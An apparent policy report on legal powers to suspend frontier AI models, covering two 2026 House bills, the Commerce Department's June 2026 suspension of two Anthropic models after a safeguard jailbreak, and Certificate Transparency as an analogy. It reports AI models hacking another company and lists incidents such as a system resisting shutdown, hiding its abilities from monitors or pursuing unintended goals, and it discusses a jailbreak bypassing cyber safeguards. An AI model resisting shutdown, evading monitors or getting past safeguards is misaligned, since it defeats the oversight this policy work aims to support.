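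The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves open whether a model's help with a weapon counts when other public models give the same help. Help counts only if it "is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model gives no more help than other public models do, much as Anthropic argued in June. Another clause suggests that this is no defense, because it excludes information only if people can find it somewhere other than an AI model.

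Each violation of an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The criminal penalties matter more, because a company earning $30 million a day from a model might find a single fine worth paying.

The bill would also require any part of the government, including the president, to use section 8 when restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions imposed for this reason under other laws would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Officials could try to avoid this by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy. The developer would then have to prove the real reason, which is difficult when the government keeps its reasons secret.

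Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would override closely related state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

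A month later, no committee had taken up the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that one House member was pressing for a September session to amend it and vote on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the full House.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

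In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases involving its own models. On July 23, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. The bill's text is dated July 13, so the incident may explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the bill's contents.

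The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to build shutdown controls before they are needed. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a hosted AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, block particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

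The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor
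- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

The Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. This makes an order harder to abuse than one based on a prediction, but it would stop the government from acting on a warning. If researchers showed that a model could help people make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it that way, the Secretary would probably have to wait. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order in that case if the risk was imminent.

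The incident list also excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, which protects researchers who provoke bad behavior on purpose. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a model that broke out of a test and attacked a real company would arguably still count as an incident.

Lieu's bill does more than Obernolte's to establish whether a shutdown has happened. The company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must verify this through an audit, the system's own records or an inspection. The company must also keep the weights and activity records, which investigators would need, and notify users as far as it can.

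The bill gives the company fewer protections. It sets no time limit on an order and requires no warning. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the shutdown continues while it waits for a reply. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is denied. But the company can go to a federal appeals court at any time in the first 60 days, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

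Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day, but an exemption could weaken this penalty considerably. If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill doesn't count it as a violation. A company whose off switch failed could keep a dangerous model running for four weeks and perhaps owe nothing. Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the exemption.

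### The Senate draft and Amodei's proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text by September 14.

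In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A power over training would matter most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. But officials would have less evidence than when using any of the other powers, because the model wouldn't exist yet. Anthropic would have to follow these rules itself, but might be better prepared for them than smaller rivals.

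### Measures short of a shutdown

A regulator that can only shut a model down completely may hesitate to use that power because doing so would harm customers so much. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams described a range of smaller steps in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, switch off a dangerous ability or forbid some uses, and keep a full shutdown for the worst cases. They also advised developers to prepare these measures in advance and set aside staff to carry them out.

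The AI Kill Switch Act adopts the phrase "deployment corrections". Under the Act, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling an ability, or moving critical work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary does not have to require any of these, so the final rule could require only the basic off switch.

The best measure depends on the problem. If criminals are using 50 stolen accounts, blocking those accounts may be enough, and other customers wouldn't notice. If anyone can get past the model's safeguards with a short piece of text, blocking accounts is pointless because the attackers will open new ones. Slowing the model down helps when an attack needs thousands of requests, but does little against someone who needs one good answer about a toxin.

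Partial measures are also harder to check. An inspector can send a model a request to confirm that it has stopped answering. To confirm that a developer has removed an ability, the inspector has to try many ways of bringing it out and may miss one. An authority that must act quickly could reasonably order a full suspension first, then let the model return in stages as each repair passes its tests.

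### The powers compared

| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US voluntary framework | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of duties or serious risk; a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate" | NSA director designates the model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Incident that has already occurred | Model judged unsafe before release |
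| Evidence | Evaluation for risk-reduction measures; unspecified for recall | Classified test of hacking ability | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination after consulting two other officials | Not known |
| Partial measures | Reduce the risk or restrict supply | Staged release, by request | By user, purpose, access or safeguard | Blocked accounts; perhaps slower service or disabled abilities | Not known |
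| Advance notice | Optional dialogue | Not specified publicly | Yes, unless too urgent | Not required | Not known |
| Publication | Not required by Article 93 | Framework itself is secret | Final orders, with redactions | Report to Congress | Not known |
| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days of early access | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | Not known |
| Appeal | EU courts | None known | Hearing, then courts after a final order | Reconsideration; appeals court within 60 days | Federal court |
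| Status | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In use since August 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Unveiled July 23, 2026 | No text by mid-September |

### Speed and due process

If officials hold a hearing before they act, a dangerous model keeps running while they prepare. If they act first, they will sometimes suspend a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the expected harm per day if it is, and *C* the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the model first is better when

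*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a suspension costs customers and the developer $5 million a day, and the suspected danger, if real, would cause $50 million a day in expected harm. Officials should then suspend the model if they think there is more than a 10% chance that the danger is real. For a short suspension, this is a strong argument for acting on evidence well short of proof.

The argument for relying on the original suspicion weakens with time, because officials who have had six weeks to test a model should know much more than they did on the first day. The FRONTIER Act reflects this: it calls for a preliminary determination at first and a full written finding by day 45. An order with no end date, as in Lieu's bill, gives officials little reason to keep investigating once the model is off.

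The formula also depends on officials estimating *H* honestly. An official has a reason to exaggerate *H* if they would be blamed for an attack but not for customers' losses, or if they dislike the company. Written reasons let a court or Congress check the estimate. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes, from full release to restriction under a named law, each with a written explanation. The developer could then appeal to a different authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary who issued the order also chooses who conducts the hearing.

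Advance notice can make the response faster as well as fairer, because the developer knows its own system and may be able to repair it within hours. Notice is much riskier if officials don't trust the developer, because the developer could use the time to publish the weights, which no later order could undo. The FRONTIER Act is therefore probably right to let the Secretary skip notice in urgent cases, though the risk of such a release should count as a reason for urgency.

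Courts can also delay an order, as one did when DigiCert tried to revoke certificates in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this during a provisional order by keeping most claims out of court, which goes further than necessary. Congress could instead let a judge review a provisional order within a week, considering only whether the Secretary had evidence and followed the required steps. The model would stay offline until the judge ruled.

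## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, before anyone had introduced the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, the US government wanted two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, taken offline. The Commerce Department sent their developer, Anthropic, a type of letter it had often used to control chip sales to China. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

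### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company who said officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported the problem to the company, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening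 or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened early on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that in a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

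Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a shutdown, and US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its older models stayed available.

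Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

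Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after eighteen days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### An "is-informed" letter

In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. These letters usually name buyers that officials suspect of working on weapons, and according to Just Security, they often come before wider, public restrictions.

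*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

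Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The 2018 Act's procedure for identifying an emerging technology includes an interagency process and public notice. Four House members from both parties wrote a letter asking whether the department had followed this procedure (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The signers included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who introduced the two suspension bills a month later.

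Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. Is-informed letters may not require such a review in general, but that doesn't settle whether the 2018 Act required one in this case.

### Whether using a model exports it

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For users in the United States, the letter therefore depended on the idea that Anthropic releases its model whenever the model answers a question.

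Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. A person using Fable 5 sends and receives text but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

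The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival that does this well gets part of what it would have gained from the weights. Similarly, though, engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still don't count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

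Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sees the legal question as more open. The weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some of a model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, and that could justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about.

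No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order covered them directly. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and if that suspension also lasted less than three weeks, it would probably end before a judge could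 rule.

### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was hard to call minor.

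Officials had other worries too. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations to use an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If this is right, Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being its only cause. That would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked without the filter that Amazon had bypassed.

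Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested (at least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5) could produce the same exploit demonstration.

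Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Sacks was mostly concerned with what the bypass might unlock and Anthropic with what it had unlocked. Getting past a filter on an easy task shows that the filter can fail, but not that it would fail on the hard tasks that only a model like Mythos 5 can do. Testers would have to try the same technique on those tasks to find out. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but the department has not published one.

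The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic, although Anthropic ran the tests and had a lot of money at stake. The company had also made the government's fears easier to believe by saying in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Some of the critics quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself.

### The repair and the promises

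Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had only gotten requests within this margin past the filters.

The new classifier has a block rate of over 99%, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse, so a persistent attacker might well lose their account before succeeding. Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help with an attack.

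Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms, but they could easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks another 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop about 10 attacks and block about 5,000 harmless requests. Users whose harmless requests were blocked would still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

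The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department had suspended a model over safeguards that its own experts rated highly.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any future model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before releasing it. The company said it would tell the government about significant bypasses of those safeguards, share the fixes for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but it isn't clear whether the government would have restored the models without these promises.

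### A scale for bypasses

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious the bypass was. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. ("Jailbreak" is the usual word for a bypass.) The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scoring works as follows:

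1. Reviewers score the capability gain, meaning how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.
2. They score breadth, meaning how many different attack tasks the technique works on.
3. They score how easily an attacker who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack.
4. They score how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.
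5. They add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

The capability gain from a bypass depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same output would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

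If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would probably also score CJS-0. This points to a weakness in the first step. A researcher who demonstrates a technique only on easy tasks will show no capability gain, so the scoring stops before anyone checks how broadly the technique works. Reviewers should have to try it on harder tasks before assigning a zero. Someone other than the developer should also choose the comparison models, since the developer has an incentive to find a weaker model that can do the same thing.

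To use the scale for revocation, a regulator would have to decide in advance which level justifies suspending a model. Otherwise the two sides could agree that a bypass was CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to suspend it.

### What customers lost

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, focuses mostly on software that called Fable 5 automatically. Some companies had set their tools to adopt the newest Claude model, so they may have come to depend on Fable 5 within its first three days without anyone deciding to. The firm advised them to find every tool that used the model, and to check whether any substitute met their own rules and their promises to customers before switching to it.

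The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access. The order was meant to reduce the danger from the models, but it interrupted an allied government's work to measure that danger.

### Speed and completeness

Few certificate revocations on the web have been as fast as this suspension. Amazon found the bypass within about two days of release, and officials issued the letter roughly a day later. Anthropic complied in less than five hours, whereas a certificate authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate with a stolen key. The models were offline about three and a half days after release.

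It is harder to judge whether the shutdown was complete. Anthropic announced that it had removed access for all users, but Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check that no cloud provider was sending requests to the suspended models by another path. The letter also did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using both models internally.

### Precision and proportionality

As written, the order was narrower than a shutdown, but it restricted access by nationality, which was a strange criterion. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British safety researcher could not. The order also barred some Anthropic employees who might have helped repair the safeguards.

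The order affected everyone in practice because it relied on information about users that Anthropic didn't have. An authority that wants a narrow order has to use distinctions the operator can already make, such as the account or the subject of the request. For a few days, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request that looked related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, as it already did with requests that Fable 5's filter caught. Either side could have proposed this on June 12. Some cybersecurity defenders would have had a worse model, but people using Fable 5 to write essays or analyze spreadsheets would have noticed no change.

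Whether a full suspension was proportionate depends partly on which day is being judged. On the first evening, even a modest chance that the bypass gave users Mythos-level hacking ability might have justified taking the models offline for a weekend. The case for suspension weakened once tests showed that weaker models could do the same tasks. By the second week, officials needed evidence that the bypass worked on harder tasks, and they have not published any.

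### Notice and reasons

Anthropic had at most a day's warning, and only four hours by its own account. Its customers had no warning, whereas DigiCert's customers had 24 hours in 2024 before it revoked their certificates over a missing underscore in domain validation records. A suspected cyberweapon is a better reason for haste, but the government had known for weeks that Fable 5 was coming and could have agreed on an emergency procedure before the release.

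The government also gave poor reasons. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the bypass, and the company worked out for itself which report they probably meant. To fix a bypass, a developer needs to know which requests got through and what the model answered. Officials could have sent that information confidentially.

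### Reinstatement and the public record

The first letter explained how to apply for a license but was to remain in force "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The four House members asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan suggest that officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model, and the government eventually accepted much less.

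The models became available again through negotiation rather than a license. In the second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", so a hospital or power company on the list couldn't count on keeping Mythos 5. In the June 30 notice, he instead wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

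Lutnick posted that notice on X. The department had never published the original letter, which became public on June 16 because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Two and a half weeks after the controls ended, S&P Global still described them as partially reversed. More importantly, other developers can't look up what Anthropic did wrong, whereas other certificate authorities could look up what Entrust did wrong.

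### Why the letter worked on Anthropic

By the government's account, Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix or withdraw Fable 5, then complied a few hours later when Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The legal threat seems to have mattered more than persuasion. It was unusually strong against Anthropic because the company is based in the United States, was valued at $965 billion and had just filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also agreed in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law.

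A developer that ignored the letter would have been a harder test. Officials could have prosecuted it or pressed its cloud providers to cut it off, but the June episode does not show how long either would take. A company hosting its model in China would have had much less to fear from the letter.

The department could have done little about an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report. Anyone with suitable hardware could run it throughout the eighteen days that the control on Fable 5 was in force, so the suspension did not keep the ability described in that report from attackers.

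## How Certificate Transparency works and why it was adopted

Nobody can revoke a false certificate without knowing it exists. In August 2011, attackers used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran for more than three weeks before Google, or even the CA named on the certificate, learned of it. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs.

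### The certificate missing from DigiNotar's records

The attackers got the certificate by breaking into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA. Prins (2011) describes the company's weak defenses in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”*, the interim report of an outside investigation. DigiNotar's certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them. The attackers issued at least 531 false certificates, for names including Facebook, Skype and the CIA.

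In a routine check on July 19, DigiNotar's staff found 128 false certificates, and they found about 200 more by July 27. They revoked these but did not immediately tell customers or the government, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They missed the Google certificate, which the attackers had created on July 10, because DigiNotar's system had no record of it.

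Status checks didn't help, for the same reason. During August, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran, queried DigiNotar's server about the Google certificate. The server normally returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of, so the browsers connected to the attackers even though the checks worked as designed.

A user in Iran exposed the fraud in late August by asking on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to sign for certain sites, including Google's, but very few other sites had this protection. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, browser makers stopped trusting the company, and by September 20 it was bankrupt. The Dutch government had also relied on DigiNotar. In *Certificate Transparency* (2014), Laurie, one of the system's designers, says that the loss of trust kept people in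 the Netherlands from buying and selling cars and from clearing customs electronically.

### From the CA to the browser

Under Certificate Transparency, a certificate works only if the CA has shown it to the public. The technical specification has the same title as the article: Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the design. For a bank's certificate, it works as follows:

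1. The CA checks that the bank controls its domain, then makes a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several transparency logs, which are public records that anyone can read and that operators can only add to. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a known CA, which keeps out spam and establishes who is responsible.
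3. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the promises into the certificate, signs it and gives it to the bank.
5. The bank's server presents the certificate to visitors. The browser checks the promises against a list of logs that its maker has approved, and refuses the connection if there are too few.
6. Monitors, who read the logs to find entries that should not be there, alert the bank if they see a certificate for its name that it did not request.

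Under the specification, wrongly issuing a precertificate is as serious as wrongly issuing a certificate, so a CA can't excuse a bad log entry by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three logs for one that lasts longer. At least two organizations must run those logs. When the maximum lifetime falls to 100 days in March 2027, two promises will be enough for every new certificate.

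The designers originally wanted proof that a certificate was already in the log, which is stronger than a promise to add it. But a reliable log runs on machines in several places, and they have to agree on the order of entries before anyone can prove that a certificate is included. Laurie explains that this could take hours or even days during an outage. CAs refused to make customers wait that long, so the designers settled for a promise, which a log can sign in under a millisecond.

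### Four certificates in a hash tree

A public log would be of little use if its operator could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It uses the same kind of short code, or hash, that can identify a file of model weights. Let H stand for the hash function, and suppose the log holds four certificates, *c*₁ to *c*₄. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

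*h*₁ = H(*c*₁), *h*₂ = H(*c*₂), *h*₃ = H(*c*₃), *h*₄ = H(*c*₄)

*left* = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *right* = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*root* = H(*left*, *right*)

The operator signs the root, which is only 32 bytes long but depends on every entry. Changing one letter of *c*₂ would change *h*₂, then *left*, then the root. (The real system also puts a different prefix before certificates and pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

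An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For *c*₂, the operator supplies *h*₁ and *right*. The person checking hashes *c*₂, combines that hash with *h*₁ to get *left*, combines *left* with *right*, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. A proof for a log of a billion certificates therefore needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

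A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root, H(*left*, *h*₃), when the log held three certificates. After the fourth certificate arrives, the operator supplies *left*, *h*₃ and *h*₄. The monitor checks that H(*left*, *h*₃) matches the saved root and that H(*left*, H(*h*₃, *h*₄)) matches the new one. If the operator had replaced *c*₁ in the meantime, *left* would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both roots. For a billion certificates, the proof takes at most 31 hashes.

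This works only if somebody has kept the old root. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to software for running logs, warns that an operator could otherwise alter an entry and rebuild the entire tree without anyone being able to tell.

### Two histories from one log

A dishonest operator could create a "split view" by keeping two trees, one for the victims of an attack and one for everyone else. Only the victims' tree would contain the false certificate for the bank, so the bank's monitor, which reads the other tree, would not see it. Every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid within its own tree, so neither the victims nor the monitor would notice anything wrong.

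The two sides can expose the operator by comparing signed roots. If they hold different roots for a log of the same size, the operator's signatures prove the fraud. The 2013 specification therefore called for all log users, including browsers, to "gossip" by exchanging the latest signed roots, but it left the method for a later document.

Browsers never put that document's ideas into practice. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a critical review on a blog about internet security, points out that browsers have no easy way to find and talk to one another. Internet standards engineers worked on some ideas but gave up, and according to the review, no browser is known to have gossiped. Organizations that monitor whole logs can compare roots much more easily. Google also tests whether the logs Chrome accepts look the same from every point of view.

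But a log operator can cheat more simply by signing a promise to add a certificate and never adding it to any tree. The browser checks only the promise, so it would accept the certificate, and no monitor would see it.

Chrome has partly guarded against this since March 2021 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*). For a small share of connections, Chrome asks Google whether it has seen the promise in a log, using a method that hides which site the user visited. If Google should have seen it but hasn't, Chrome reports the certificate.

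Sampling like this catches large attacks far better than small ones. Suppose Chrome checks one connection in 10,000. In an attack on the scale of DigiNotar's, with at least one connection from each of 300,000 addresses, Chrome would almost certainly check at least one of the affected connections. If an attack targeted one journalist who connected 50 times, the chance of detection would be about 0.5%. Even if Chrome detected the attack, an attacker who controlled the journalist's network could try to block the report.

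Such an attack would still need a dishonest or hacked CA and two cooperating log operators. In 2023 Chrome accepted logs from six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. Most of them also issue certificates, and a dishonest CA that ran its own accepted log would need only one other operator to cooperate. Until April 2022 one of the logs had to be Google's, but *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that rule with the requirement for two different operators. This made the system less dependent on Google, but Chrome users still rely on Google to detect when a log operator breaks its promise.

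Monitors use the hash tree, and without it they would find it much harder to prove that an operator had rewritten the log's history. Educated Guesswork concludes that the tree is mostly unnecessary, because if browsers simply trust the logs, the logs could sign and publish each certificate without it. This argument is largely right for browsers.

### How logging became compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages, starting with extended validation certificates.

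| Date | Browser | Certificates that needed logging |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2015 | Chrome | Extended validation certificates |
| June 1, 2016 | Chrome | New certificates from Symantec |
| April 30, 2018 | Chrome | All certificates issued after this date |
| October 2018 | Safari | New certificates |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop (version 135) | All certificates from CAs in Mozilla's program |
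| November 2025 | Firefox on Android (version 145) | The same |

The penalty in the first stage was mild. If a CA had not logged a site's extended validation certificate, Chrome stopped displaying the company's name beside the address but still opened the site. Google had announced this in September 2013, but most CAs did nothing until the month before the deadline, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, a study by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, most of them Google engineers. Chrome waived the new requirement for certificates that were already in use and in the logs.

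In September 2015, Google found a precertificate in the logs for google.com that it had never requested, issued under the Thawte brand of Symantec, one of the largest CAs. It was for an extended validation certificate, so it was probably logged because of the rule that had taken effect that January. Symantec had also issued test certificates for other domains it did not control.

Google then made logging a condition of trusting any new Symantec certificate. This caused some errors at first because several popular public sites had accidentally selected a Symantec option, meant for private sites, that removed parts of domain names from the logs. Chrome rejected their certificates. These and other logging errors made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in one week of September 2016, and 0.3% five weeks later.

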